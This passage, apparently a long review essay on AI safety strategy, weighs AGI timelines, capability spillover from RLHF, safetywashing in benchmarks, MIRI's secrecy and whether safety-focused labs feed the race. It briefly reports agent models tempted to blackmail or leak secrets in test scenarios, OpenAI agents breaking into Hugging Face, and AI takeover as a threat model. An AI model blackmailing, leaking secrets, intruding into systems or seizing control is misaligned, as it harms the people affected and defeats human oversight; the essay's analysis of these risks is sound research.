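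Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* bears on that last problem. Carlsmith is most optimistic about handing over research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and he hopes such research would help them automate the rest safely. Much of the theory that Nesov wants to preserve is harder to check. If Carlsmith is right, a theorist with two years left should state the problem precisely, record which approaches failed and why, and work out how someone could recognise a correct answer, rather than race towards a finished result. Work that mainly needs engineering can wait until AI makes engineering much easier.

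### Which scenario gives effort the most effect?

People who are unsure when AGI will come also have to decide which possibility to prepare for. Many in the field favour the short one, because fewer people will have time to help and the danger is greater. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill question this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note they call rough. They separate how likely a scenario is from leverage, which is how much good a given effort would do if that scenario came true. The priority of preparing for a scenario is then

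$$\text{priority} = \text{probability} \times \text{leverage}$$

They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research: 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) and 2045 (long). They also distinguish between preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, and improving the future that follows if no takeover happens. The leverage of work against takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover, so this work does less good if people would probably end up under a dictatorship anyway. The leverage of work on improving the future is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

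Taylor and MacAskill conclude that the available reduction in risk is probably greater on short timelines. Longer timelines would give the field more time to grow. If it grew at 10–25% a year, as the effective altruism community has in the past, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. But governments and others would also have more time to act, which would leave less for any one person to add. Takeoff would probably be slower too, so the risk would be lower to begin with.

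Each of them estimated how good the future would be without a takeover by guessing four probabilities and multiplying them. Each row gives the probability if things went well in the rows above.

| Chance of each outcome (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
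| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They reason well and bargain fairly with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Taylor's figures imply that the future would be 29% better on medium timelines than on short ones, and MacAskill's imply 54%, a range they summarise as 30–50%. The two disagree widely about how good the future is likely to be, mainly because of their figures in the values row, but most of that difference cancels out when they compare one date with another. Both also rate medium timelines well above long ones. However, Forethought gives the product of Taylor's four figures for 2045 as 0.14, when they multiply to 0.16. Correcting this reduces her estimate of how much better medium timelines are than long ones from 93% to about 75%.

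For the first row, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance in 2027 of gaining enough power to dominate everyone else, with a 22% risk that a small group then seizes control. She gives China a 10% chance, with a 50% risk. Together these imply a 24% chance of extreme concentration of power and a 76% chance of avoiding it. By 2035, the American risk has fallen to 10% because people have had longer to prepare, but China's chance of dominating has risen to 30%, and it reaches 50% by 2045. The decline after 2035 therefore depends heavily on guesses about which country will lead and what it would do with its lead.

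Given the 30–50% figure, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AGI came in 2035 should focus on 2027 only if she could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AGI came then. This comparison ignores how likely each date is. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition.

Funders have less leverage if little time is left, because skilled people will be scarcer than money and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the deadline. With more time, funders can build up organisations gradually. They may also have longer to pay for AI researchers of about human level, whose numbers can grow much faster than a human staff. Taylor and MacAskill therefore think work to prevent takeover has the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years, with direct work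 towards the short end of that range and funding towards the long end. They think work on improving the future has the most leverage on timelines of 10 years or more, because the chance of avoiding takeover is higher then.

Their conclusion about takeover work depends on a small difference between uncertain estimates. They admit that they might have favored short timelines on another day, and say their main point is that people should count the value of the future at all. Differences in probability can also easily outweigh a gap of that size. Someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should prepare for 2027 even if her work would do 50% more good in 2035. The case for long-term funding is much weaker under the AI Futures Project's November forecasts than it looked in January.

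### Planning for many dates at once

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that informed people disagree so much about AI timelines that everyone should spread their expectations over many years rather than pick a date. His median for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three years to 100. Even Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, well known for his short timelines, had a wide spread at the time. He thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then.

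Ord uses the example of writing a book to show how AI timelines affect plans. A book takes about five years to have an effect, including the time to write it, publish it and find readers. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so he reduces the book's expected value by 20%. The book is still the better choice if, before that reduction, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for timelines.

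Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment on *Broad Timelines*. He gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. This might happen before Ord's threshold, but if safety work has to be finished by then, a five-year project loses half its expected value and has to be twice as good as a quick one. Greenblatt also expects most work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AGI comes later, and thinks work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AGI comes soon. A critic answered that work aimed at short timelines can do harm if AGI comes later, because companies have used the belief that AGI is near to justify building more powerful models.

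Ord has since accepted much of this. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he agrees that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready. He also accepts that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value. But he argues that a new institution or field of study might do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative, which would easily make up for the loss. METR's November report, published after both the essay and the interview, is a good reason to assume the 50% loss. Few people have a project that is 10 times better than their next best option, though those who do should probably continue with it.

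Some people propose doing the work that suits short timelines now and the rest later, if timelines turn out to be longer. This works for tasks that can wait, but not for serial work such as completing a doctorate, building a movement or negotiating a complicated treaty, which can't be rushed at the end.

The choice also depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is, so two researchers who expect AGI at the same time can reasonably make opposite plans. If disaster is unlikely overall, most of the danger lies in worlds where AGI arrives before anyone is ready, and researchers should prepare for short timelines. Those who think disaster is almost certain unless the field gets decades should prepare for long timelines, because those are the only worlds where it can still be prevented.

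The EA Forum essay *Enough about AI timelines* suggests looking for work that is worth doing no matter when AGI arrives, and warns that people who change strategy whenever a new model comes out have probably chosen badly. This advice is sensible for many technical projects, but some choices do depend on the date. Forethought points out that if AGI comes in 2027, outreach to high school students is worth much less, while detailed plans that use existing techniques are worth more.

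Ord would divide the work so that someone prepares for each plausible timeline and nobody has to prepare for all of them. In his view, people who are well placed to achieve something this year should do that, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up. He compares the situation to a town beside a volcano, which needs an evacuation plan in case of an eruption this year and earthworks in case the eruption is ten years away. He thinks governments still give too little attention to short timelines, while AI safety specialists may be neglecting long-term work.

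One reader of *Broad Timelines* doubts that safety specialists have prepared properly even for AGI arriving early. The reader argues that most of them work on alignment, which is less likely to succeed with less time, and that too few are trying to lengthen timelines. Soares's model supports this complaint, because with AGI 24 years away, two more years would let the field succeed but no amount of hiring would.

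## Does safety research itself speed up AI capabilities?

Some safety research does make AI more capable, an effect called capability spillover. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers developed to make AI systems do what people want and OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT. Most safety research has had a far smaller effect than RLHF, and people still disagree about how large RLHF's effect was. In early 2023, two people in that debate estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT, and their estimates ranged from one week to 16 weeks.

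### How human feedback got into ChatGPT

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. At that stage it can continue a passage fluently, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because one question sometimes follows another in real text.

RLHF builds on such a model. People look at pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores until they fit what people chose:

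$$\text{chance that people prefer A to B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A leads by two points. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model grades them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can grade far more answers than people could read. But it rewards whatever looks good to people, so a convincing wrong answer can beat a right one.

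Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to the end of 2020. He recalls that most machine learning researchers he talked to at the start thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He was mainly interested in the harder problem of how people could supervise systems whose work they can't easily judge. The methods he planned to use for that also depended on human judgments, so he wanted to get the simple version working first. His manager Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of simulating it.

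The first results came out in 2017. Geoffrey Irving then started a larger team at OpenAI to apply the method to language models, and the team finished its first project in 2019. A follow-up study brought the method close to production quality. Some of the team then began building it into OpenAI's products and became a separate group under Ryan Lowe. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) used human feedback as an example of safety work that can predictably improve capabilities as a side effect. They pointed out that users prefer smarter models, so training a model to satisfy users' preferences about tasks can amount to making it smarter. They suggested that safety researchers instead model lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge.

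### How much difference did it make?

Christiano published a defence of his work in early 2023, arguing that researchers can't learn much about how human feedback fails until someone has made it work. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same machinery. He also worried that a safety field that avoided everything useful would leave its members without engineering experience when they needed it.

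As for the harms, he thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, since developers could get similar results by training a model to imitate good answers. He also thought they would eventually have adopted RLHF anyway, and that holding it back would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated what the models could do and then caught up suddenly. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer.

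Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He credited ChatGPT with starting a race between Google and Microsoft and estimated that it had led to about $10 billion in extra AI investment. He also accused RLHF's defenders of contradicting themselves. When they justified the research, they said others probably wouldn't do it, but when they discussed the harm, they said others would have done it anyway.

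Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to do it, and that doing it early let safety researchers start on the next problem sooner. He thought ChatGPT was popular for other reasons: it was free and easy to use, OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3.

The two disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka explained that he was counting total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he thought this money was going more directly towards AGI than most AI investment and that ChatGPT might have changed the race altogether. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so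 his figures imply that RLHF brought powerful AI at least four to eight weeks closer.

A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as a sign that a chatbot wasn't commercially viable without the method. Others thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did. Nobody in the discussion knew what Microsoft had done, so Sydney is weak evidence for either side.

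Comparisons of ordinary answers may understate the value of RLHF, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares most about its worst answers, and human feedback may help more with those. Habryka is therefore probably right that RLHF helped make ChatGPT a product. But companies stood to earn so much from chatbots that they would have had strong reason to develop RLHF, or something like it, themselves. The original research sped up capabilities only by the time this would have taken them, which was probably weeks or months rather than years.

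One commenter suggested that safety researchers leave such work to the companies, which needed it for their products, and concentrate on the problems that RLHF wouldn't solve. Christiano doesn't regard every improvement to RLHF as alignment research. He thinks each project needs its own argument that it addresses an important failure.

### Tests that become targets

Once researchers turn a safety problem into a test, companies can compete on it. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people can't easily answer by searching the web. Its creators built it to study how people could get reliable answers from AI that knows more than they do. Companies now publish their models' GPQA scores as a sign of scientific ability, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses GPQA as half of its measure of general knowledge. METR's time-horizon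 chart has also become a target for companies.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how many safety tests were really capability tests. They gave 26 chat models 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weights that best separated the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation between them. They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety test, a higher score counts as safer.

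| Test | What it checks | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for experiments on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people like | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, for the same kind of experiments as QuALITY | 77.7% |
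| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the tests in the first five rows look like capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety tests they examined were highly correlated with capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. One of their examples is Google DeepMind, which reported better results on part of a bias test called BBQ. The test's creators had included that part only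 for comparison, and its correlation with capability was 76.8%.

The choice of formula alone can decide which kind of test researchers end up with. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the error in the model's confidence to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. For a model with accuracy $a$ that always states confidence $c$, it comes to

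$$(a - c)^2 + a(1 - a)$$

and lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and claims only 80% confidence is worse calibrated, yet it scores 0.07. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between the Brier score and accuracy in language models. For a measure based on the first term alone, the correlation was 20.1%.

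These figures show that building a more capable model raises many safety scores, but not that research aimed at those scores speeds up capabilities. Such research speeds up capabilities only if it raises the scores by making models smarter in ways that others weren't already pursuing. A property that improves with capability can still be essential for safety, though it may not need extra safety researchers. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety test also report how its scores correlate with capability, and that safety researchers choose problems that larger models won't fix.

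Two studies from 2026 support the general finding but complicate it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same kind, although more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result companies report in recent model releases, ranked models more like a reasoning test would. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it through bias or poor reasoning.

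Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and of whether they refuse harmless ones, measured something separate from capability. Models that did well on one kind of test tended to do badly on the other. But Desai and colleagues also found that how tests were scored, especially whether they used an AI judge, often predicted agreement between them better than what they tested did. A low correlation with capability may therefore partly reflect the scoring method.

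Wang and colleagues studied about 20 AI models from 2024 and 2025 working as agents. Models with more knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but behaved worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets (−0.44). The second correlation shrank to −0.16, with wide uncertainty, when Wang and colleagues added 19 more models, so the study doesn't establish that smarter agents are more dangerous. But there is also little sign that they become safer automatically. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced their vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains would predict. This suggests that at least some safety work can succeed without making models much more capable.

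### Insight, people and publicity

Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of models, could also help people build better ones. Soares has supported the field but urged its members to keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities. Interpretability has helped improve a model design at least once, though modestly. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, small circuits that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. Later that year, a group led from Stanford University was working on a rival to the transformer, the standard design for language models. The group used tests of the same skill to find out why the rival design was worse at language, then improved it. Because the group was already working on that design, the insight probably saved it time rather than starting something new.

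Safety researchers also take their knowledge with them when they move into capabilities work. Zvi Mowshowitz has warned that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mainly on capabilities. Safety staff in Lowe's group at OpenAI moved into product work, and some companies have grown out of safety teams. Christiano thinks this is a stronger criticism of his own record than his work on RLHF. He thinks that if the safety community did harm at OpenAI, it was mostly because people who cared about safety helped to train language models at all.

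Finally, a demonstration can attract money and competitors even if nobody publishes the method. EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, claimed that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 when it published the paper, because the paper showed that such a model was possible. Hobbhahn and Räuker cite this claim when discussing the same risk for safety groups that build cutting-edge systems. ChatGPT had a much larger audience than GPT-3, with analysts at the bank UBS estimating that it reached 100 million monthly users within two months. Google concluded that it had to respond, without needing to see OpenAI's code.

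### Secrecy and its costs

Soares's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adopted one of the strictest publication policies. Under its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), most results would stay internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI used two examples from mathematics to explain why it is hard to tell whether a safety idea will also speed up capabilities. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower limits for each result, which show how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers any faster, and an alignment idea of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI thought its own ideas could be of either kind and that it could take years to find out which.

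The institute also expected secrecy to speed up its work. Its researchers had noticed themselves avoiding whole lines of thought for fear of where these might lead, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. They also no longer had to spend time explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders, few of whom had found them useful.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) includes a former staff member's account of how secrecy hindered his team's research. Kwa joined a small team at MIRI in September 2022. Soares mentored the team but kept most of his detailed ideas from them because the ideas were close to capabilities research. The worry was that his way of thinking would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI. Before sharing anything, team members had to work out which parts of it came from Soares, so they shared very little. When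 they did talk to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa says he would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner.

Kwa concluded that the team had been "overly cautious" and didn't have enough evidence for its fears. He would have preferred to work openly until the team produced something impressive, then switch to working privately. But he also attributed the team's trouble to its inexperience and a schedule that gave it one week with Soares in every six. MIRI had already scaled back its alignment research ambitions in 2021 and 2022, according to MIRI (2024). Nobody outside MIRI can tell whether its secrecy prevented a spillover or protected ideas that had no practical use.

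The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment* extends the complaint to the whole field. It argues that people who worry about AI risk had begun to treat slower progress as a goal in itself. By its account, they avoided promising topics, talked less freely to each other and kept alignment research from the people building powerful systems, all for at most a minor slowdown. The essay also argues that working out how to build a safe general intelligence requires learning something about how to build one at all, so researchers who avoid anything that might advance capabilities will also avoid the most useful work.

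This seems right about blanket secrecy, although the essay doesn't estimate the slowdown, and its best evidence of harm to safety research is Kwa's account. One reply defended deciding case by case whether to share an idea. Suppose a researcher has an idea that, if correct, AI developers are bound to discover on the way to AGI. She can keep it private, think about its safety implications, and discuss them openly once someone else publishes it. That delays safety work less than it might seem, provided she can make progress alone.

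Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers reduce spillovers by choosing different projects, which doesn't require hiding anything. They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves both a safety goal and general performance, and to prefer methods that advance the safety goal with little gain in general performance. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a system notices that an input is unlike anything it has seen before. More accurate image models are usually better at this, but researchers have also found methods that improve detection with hardly any gain in accuracy. Some people object that certain safety problems can be studied only in more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that the rest of the field will build those models anyway.

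### Is it enough to help safety more than capabilities?

Researchers often defend a project by saying that it advances safety more than capabilities. Suppose a method raises a safety score by 20% and a capability score by 2%. The ten-to-one ratio doesn't show that the method helps safety overall, because the two percentages measure different things. To judge that, we need to compare the safety work the method contributes with the time its side effects take away from everyone else who works on safety.

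In a hypothetical case, a team makes up 1% of the safety field, and dangerous systems are three years away. In a year, the team does as much work as the whole field does in about 3.7 days. If its results make capability progress 0.1% faster from then on, the field loses about 1.1 days before dangerous systems arrive, so the project is worthwhile. If they make progress 2% faster, the field loses about three weeks, and the project does more harm than good. The break-even point is a speedup of about a third of 1%.

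The worthwhile project becomes harmful, even with the same effects, if dangerous systems are 30 years away instead of three, because a lasting speed-up of 0.1% then brings them about 11 days closer. MIRI made a related point in 2018, writing that spillovers from its theories would matter less on short timelines because capabilities researchers would have little time to use them. Hobbhahn and Räuker conclude the opposite, that short timelines make every bit of acceleration damaging. They are right about a one-off jump, which removes the same number of days whenever it comes, and so a larger share of a short timeline.

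This sum also treats all safety work as interchangeable. Soares objects that parallel work can't replace lost serial time. He considers theoretical research more serial, and accepts some risk of spillover from it as long as researchers are careful about what they publish.

Most safety projects probably speed up capabilities very little, because the rest of AI research is so much larger. Hobbhahn and Räuker counted 533 papers on AI safety in 2021, against at least 35,000 on AI and machine learning in general, or about 1.5%. Even if the average safety paper advanced capabilities as much as the average AI paper, which is surely too generous an assumption, stopping all safety research for three years would slow progress by only about 1.5%, or 16 days.

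But averages are a poor guide, because a few results have most of the impact. RLHF, for example, came from a small group, and Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020. Hobbhahn and Räuker add that safety researchers may cause more than their share of acceleration, since many focus on the most powerful systems. Researchers who study why existing models fail can usually ignore the risk of speeding up capabilities, but those whose methods would make a model much easier to sell should ask how soon a company would have found them anyway.

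Whether faster AI progress hurts safety also depends on when it happens. Christiano has argued that faster progress early on is partly offset by slower progress later, because it uses up easy gains. In his example, speeding up progress takes away a year now but adds back half a year later. If safety researchers get twice as much done in a later year, when the systems they study are closer to the dangerous ones, the half year gained makes up for the year lost. By that reasoning, he thinks the world would probably have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010. He also thinks faster progress had become harmful on balance by around the time GPT-3 appeared, and his critics in that discussion would put the turning point one model earlier, at GPT-2.

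## Do companies founded for safety slow the race or feed it?

Several people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they would take safety more seriously than OpenAI did. OpenAI's founders had made a similar complaint about Google six years earlier. Both companies have sped up the race, but rivals have also copied some of Anthropic's safety practices. People disagree about whether that was worth the extra speed.

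### How three companies began

In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, one of the first companies to aim for AGI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI the following year as a nonprofit, partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology. OpenAI later took billions of dollars from Microsoft and stopped sharing its technology openly, which drove out the future founders of Anthropic, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*.

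OpenAI did more than any other company to start the current race. The journalist Karen Hao reports that GPT-3 excited researchers at Google and Meta, but that their managers wouldn't spend heavily on large language models until ChatGPT came out. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, wanted his division to pool its computing power for one giant model, but Google's leaders turned him down. After ChatGPT, Google merged its two AI groups to build Gemini, Meta joined the race, and Chinese investors began to pay for very large models.

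Dario Amodei helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. By Hao's account, he wanted OpenAI to build the largest model it could as fast as possible but delay its release, so that the company would have time to make it safe before others caught up. OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3 anyway. Amodei and others left, and they had to start a competitor soon or not at all, because each generation of models cost much more to train than the last. One of them told Hao they were "on a clock".

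Anthropic held back at first. Amodei says he decided in the summer of 2022 not to release a powerful model because he worried about the risks, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT a few months later. From 2023 Anthropic competed openly. That July, its chatbot could read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In October 2024, Anthropic became the first frontier company to offer an agent that could operate a computer.

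Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had directed much of its research, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, which would spare it the pressure of product launches. It raised about $3 billion in its first year. Because it launched no products for rivals to respond to, it probably sped them up much less than OpenAI or Anthropic did, but it still competed with them for researchers and chips.

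### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks a careful company can make its rivals more careful. When a company becomes known for adopting a responsible practice, some job candidates with several offers choose it for that reason. Amodei asks these candidates to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also adopt safety methods that the company publishes.

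Amodei says his strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he concedes that it works best for the leading company, though he adds in a footnote that it still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. He also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall.

On this point, Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which is a bad trade if even the best company's practices are inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, so rivals may overestimate how much candidates care about it.

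Anthropic hasn't always seemed willing to come second. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses a list of complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which includes Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". That could be true of research that needs the strongest models, but it goes further than Amodei's footnote.

Safety frameworks are the clearest example of a practice that spread. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then wrote their own frameworks, and California and New York put the idea into law, as Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts. But the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so competition for recruits wasn't the only pressure on them.

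OpenAI copied another practice much faster. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. He responded within days, too soon for OpenAI to have lost recruits over it. OpenAI also had its own reasons to welcome inspection, because its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

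The most demanding commitment in Anthropic's framework was a promise to stop training a model if the company couldn't make it safe enough. Anthropic dropped that promise in early 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors carried on.

Amodei's own account of recruitment suggests why. A rival will copy a practice if the recruits and customers it gains outweigh the disadvantages. That may well be true of writing a safety report or giving a few evaluators access, but is much less likely to be true of going months without a new model while others release theirs. The race to the top should therefore spread reports and evaluations more easily than restraint in releasing models, and so far it has.

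Anthropic has still made some expensive choices on its own. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei mentions delaying its Mythos model, aggressively filtering out dangerous biology requests and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost the company a lot, but thinks it had little alternative in several cases.

### One more competitor

Being safer than its rivals isn't enough for a new company to make the world safer. Suppose four companies are building dangerous systems, and each has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. A fifth company is more careful and has a 2% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company causes a disaster is

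$$1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

where each $p$ is one company's risk. The table shows how the result depends on what the fifth company does to the other four. All the numbers are invented.

| What happens | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|
| The fifth company never exists | 18.5% |
| It joins, and the others don't change | 20.2% |
| It joins, and the others copy it and cut their risk to 4% each | 16.8% |
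| It takes the place of one of the four | 16.0% |
| It joins, and the others hurry, which raises their risk to 6% each | 23.5% |

A careful new company adds risk unless it makes other companies safer or replaces them. In this example, it adds no net risk if the other four cut their risk from 5% to about 4.5%. The calculation leaves out any help the new company's AI systems might give in defending against other people's AI systems, a benefit Amodei expects to be important.

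Critics of Anthropic think it belongs in the last row. They point out that its founders had already pushed OpenAI to build larger models quickly, then started a company that needed ever more money to keep up. Early funding came from investors worried about AI risk, including Jaan Tallinn, and Amazon later invested $8 billion. Calvin's list also includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that, whatever Amodei's motives, the company asking everyone to slow down is winning the race.

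Tallinn has replied that critics wrongly assume AI wouldn't get built without his money. But he accepts that the criticism is fair if he treats his choice as a policy that others who reason like him will also follow. Each investor may be right that their own money makes almost no difference to the pace of AI, but a few dozen who reason this way can together fund a frontier company.

Anthropic's defenders reply that its founders and staff would otherwise have built the same models somewhere less careful. Carlsmith, who left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025, feels worse about an AI industry without Anthropic than one with it, though he says he is less sure than he would like to be. Even a harsh critic, CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic has probably made some rivals' safety practices better than they would have been. CA23 believes Anthropic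 plans to race ahead and then use its lead for alignment research, but doubts that the lead will be even a month.

Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic or OpenAI, so these comparisons are judgements, but Google's delay is good evidence that OpenAI brought the race forward. Google had the money, the researchers and the transformer, which its own staff had invented, yet it didn't make a serious attempt until ChatGPT forced it to. This doesn't show how much longer Google would have waited. Habryka and Christiano, who argued over the effects of ChatGPT in 2023, estimated that it brought powerful AI forward by weeks, while critics who rely on Hao's history guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by several years. The estimates differ partly because a chatbot that arrives years early needn't bring powerful AI forward by as much.

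The best evidence about the race to the top would be rivals' records of why they adopted a practice. Amodei's explanation would look strong if OpenAI's managers wrote that they were losing recruits to Anthropic over safety frameworks, and weak if they wrote mainly about government requests. A survey of people who had turned down each company would also help. For now, the public evidence on how recruitment changes rivals' behaviour is mostly Amodei's own account, and he doesn't name the practices he has in mind.

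### Selling safety

Small safety startups sell tests of dangerous behaviour, software that monitors AI agents, or interpretability tools, and they don't usually train frontier models. The investor Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, makes the case for these startups in *How profits can drive AI safety*. He points to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that makes people confident enough to do business online. His fund has backed Lucid Computing, which can prove where an AI system is running, and the AI Underwriting Company, which writes insurance standards for AI agents.

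A company that expects profits can raise money from far more people than a charity can. Investors put an estimated $190 billion into AI startups in 2025. One of these startups, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest AI safety funders give away in a year. Investors can also decide faster than most charitable funders, which matters to anyone who expects there to be little time for safety work.

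A startup also finds out that nobody wants its product when customers refuse to pay, while a researcher with a grant can spend years on something nobody will use. A product can reach banks and hospitals where nobody would read a research paper, and governments can more easily require companies to use a safety tool that is already on sale.

This feedback is least useful for the most serious risks. Customers can tell whether a monitoring tool catches the mistakes their AI agents make today, but not whether it would catch a future system that was trying to deceive them. Ralston himself says that profit alone is unlikely to solve the problem of misaligned systems that threaten human survival, and that solving it will take public money and international cooperation.

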